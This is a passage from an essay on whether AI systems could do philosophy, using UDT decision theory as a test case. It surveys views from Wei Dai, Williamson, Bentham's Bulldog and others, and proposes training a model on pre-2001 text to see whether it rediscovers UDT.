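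He added that people often can't recognize good philosophy, citing the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers. This is weak evidence, because it assumes that the philosophers are wrong about the question in dispute. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post of July 2026, Dai lists being bad at philosophy among the human flaws that will take a long time to correct. The philosopher Toby Ord was sympathetic, but wasn't sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. The numbered copies are better evidence for Dai's worry than two-boxing is. Dai made a mistake that everyone could recognize once he had described it, yet people who were looking for faults missed it for six months. This shows that the work is difficult, but not that AI systems would find it harder than science.

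*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, posted in April 2026, presents a more hopeful view. Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is one science among others, and that its methods differ from those of physics no more than other sciences' methods differ from each other. He thinks it advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than rare leaps by visionaries. If so, AI systems that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, with many copies working on different parts of a problem. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely right, but wanted the opposing view to be heard.

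Much of the work on UDT looks the way Williamson would expect. Several people supplied parts of Dai's algorithm, readers used small examples to find faults in it, and others repaired them. Scientists and mathematicians also have to decide, without proof, which questions are worth asking and which definitions to use. But they usually come to agree well enough to carry on, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers have disagreed about what counts as success since 1969.

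Dai replied in the comments by asking why, if philosophy is an ordinary science, people understand its method so much less than that of other sciences. Logic and set theory formalize mathematics, and predicting with the universal prior formalizes science, though both formalizations are far from perfect. He knows of nothing similar for philosophy. His example from science is awkward because he had argued in 2010 that the universal prior is probably wrong. Scientists also did well for centuries without it, so people may be able to automate philosophy before anyone has formalized it, although it would then be harder to tell whether they had succeeded.

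In *Can AI do philosophy?* (July 2026), Bentham's Bulldog gave odds of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He expects AI systems to get closer than people do even if they fall short. He accepts that nobody can verify most philosophical answers, but points out that people know many things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. People have some philosophical ability even though evolution didn't select for it, so he thinks developers who aim for it directly should do better. He puts current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates.

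Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know that the thirders are right about Sleeping Beauty, though he invites readers to substitute their own example. Such examples may be hard to use for grading an AI, because a supporter of UDT who accepts Armstrong's calculations may regard the thirder position as a preference rather than as knowledge.

In one of his plans, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the graders' own conclusions. Developers use the grades to improve the systems, and each improved generation grades the next. This works only if judges can recognize philosophy that is better than their own. They can often find faults in it: soon after Yudkowsky described TDT, a commenter on LessWrong found a case in which it is reflectively inconsistent, which was surely easier than inventing the theory. Judging a whole theory is harder. Readers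 who understood FDT disagreed about whether it was an advance, so the process may produce quite different results if it starts with academic decision theorists than if it starts with alignment researchers. In a discussion that Forethought published, Fin Moorhouse also doubted that AI systems can evaluate each other as well as such a plan requires.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan of Carl Shulman's may be the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, such as by relying more on intuition or on simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then put philosophical questions to those that did best. People who do well on checkable questions still disagree about Newcomb-like problems. Neal, a statistician, defends CDT, while Critch, a mathematician, thinks the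 FairBot theorem counts against it. Shulman's systems would differ in more controlled ways than Neal and Critch do, so comparing them might reveal more. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that some answers may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

Both plans treat agreement between different systems as a sign of truth, which requires the systems to reach their conclusions independently. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* reports that the leading language models all favour one box. A commenter pointed out that some of them called the predictor "Omega", LessWrong's name for it, which suggests that they learned both the name and the opinion from the forum.

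Others doubt that there is a correct method to find. Connor Leahy told Dai in 2023 that people may just be improvising from their instincts and surroundings, with no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. He thought abstract reasoning goes astray without regular contact with reality, and expected to learn more philosophy from building his company than from thinking in isolation. Dai said he had also considered the possibility that there is no right way to do philosophy, and wished more people would study it.

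The lasting split between LessWrong and academic decision theorists fits Leahy's doubt, but it would also fit a question whose answer is very hard to find. The doubt is less plausible for smaller questions. An algorithm that makes the two numbered copies choose the same letter has failed by its designer's own standard, whatever anyone's instincts. So if there is no correct method, that is probably true only of choosing the standard. One commenter thought this would make metaphilosophy more urgent, because people couldn't leave the right choice for an AI to discover and would need to decide which approaches they endorse before handing decisions over.

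The *AI philosophy competition*, organized by the philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, may soon provide some evidence about what AI systems can do. It closed on 31 October 2026, and the organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January. It offers $6,000 for the best three entries and $5,000 for creative methods. A committee will judge the entries, so the results will depend partly on the judges' standards.

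### Could an AI rediscover UDT?

A more controlled test would be to train a model only on text written before UDT and see whether it arrives at the theory. No one appears to have published a plan to do this. The closest proposal is *Vintage Large Language Models*, which suggests training models on text up to a certain date and asking them to reinvent later ideas. A model trained on text up to 1989, for example, could try to reinvent the web, quantum computing and behavioural economics.

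Telling an existing model to forget UDT would not be enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that models trained on present-day text may bring present-day knowledge into their answers about the past, however carefully someone prompts or adjusts them. Training a new model only on old text avoids this but is expensive. The text would have to end before 2001, when Dai sent a mailing list an early version of the idea he posted in 2009. A model trained on texts up to 2000 could still learn about Newcomb's problem, Gauthier's dispositions, McClennen's resolute choice and the absent-minded driver.

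Grading could be partly automatic. If the model wrote an algorithm, the testers could run it on counterfactual mugging and the numbered copies to check whether it chose a whole policy without updating. It would be harder to ask the question without giving away the answer. If the testers gave the model Dai's collection of puzzles and asked for one program to solve them all, they would have taken two of his most important steps for it. If they asked only what is wrong with decision theory, someone would have to judge the replies.

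The testers could make use of this difficulty by varying the hints. Some copies of the model might get the puzzles one at a time and others all together, and only some might be told that the agent is a program. Dai developed UDT only once, so his history can't show which of his moves mattered. Hundreds of runs with different hints could give some idea, at least for that model. The testers would still have to decide how to judge a run that failed to rediscover UDT but produced a better defence of CDT, which many decision theorists would consider the better philosophy.
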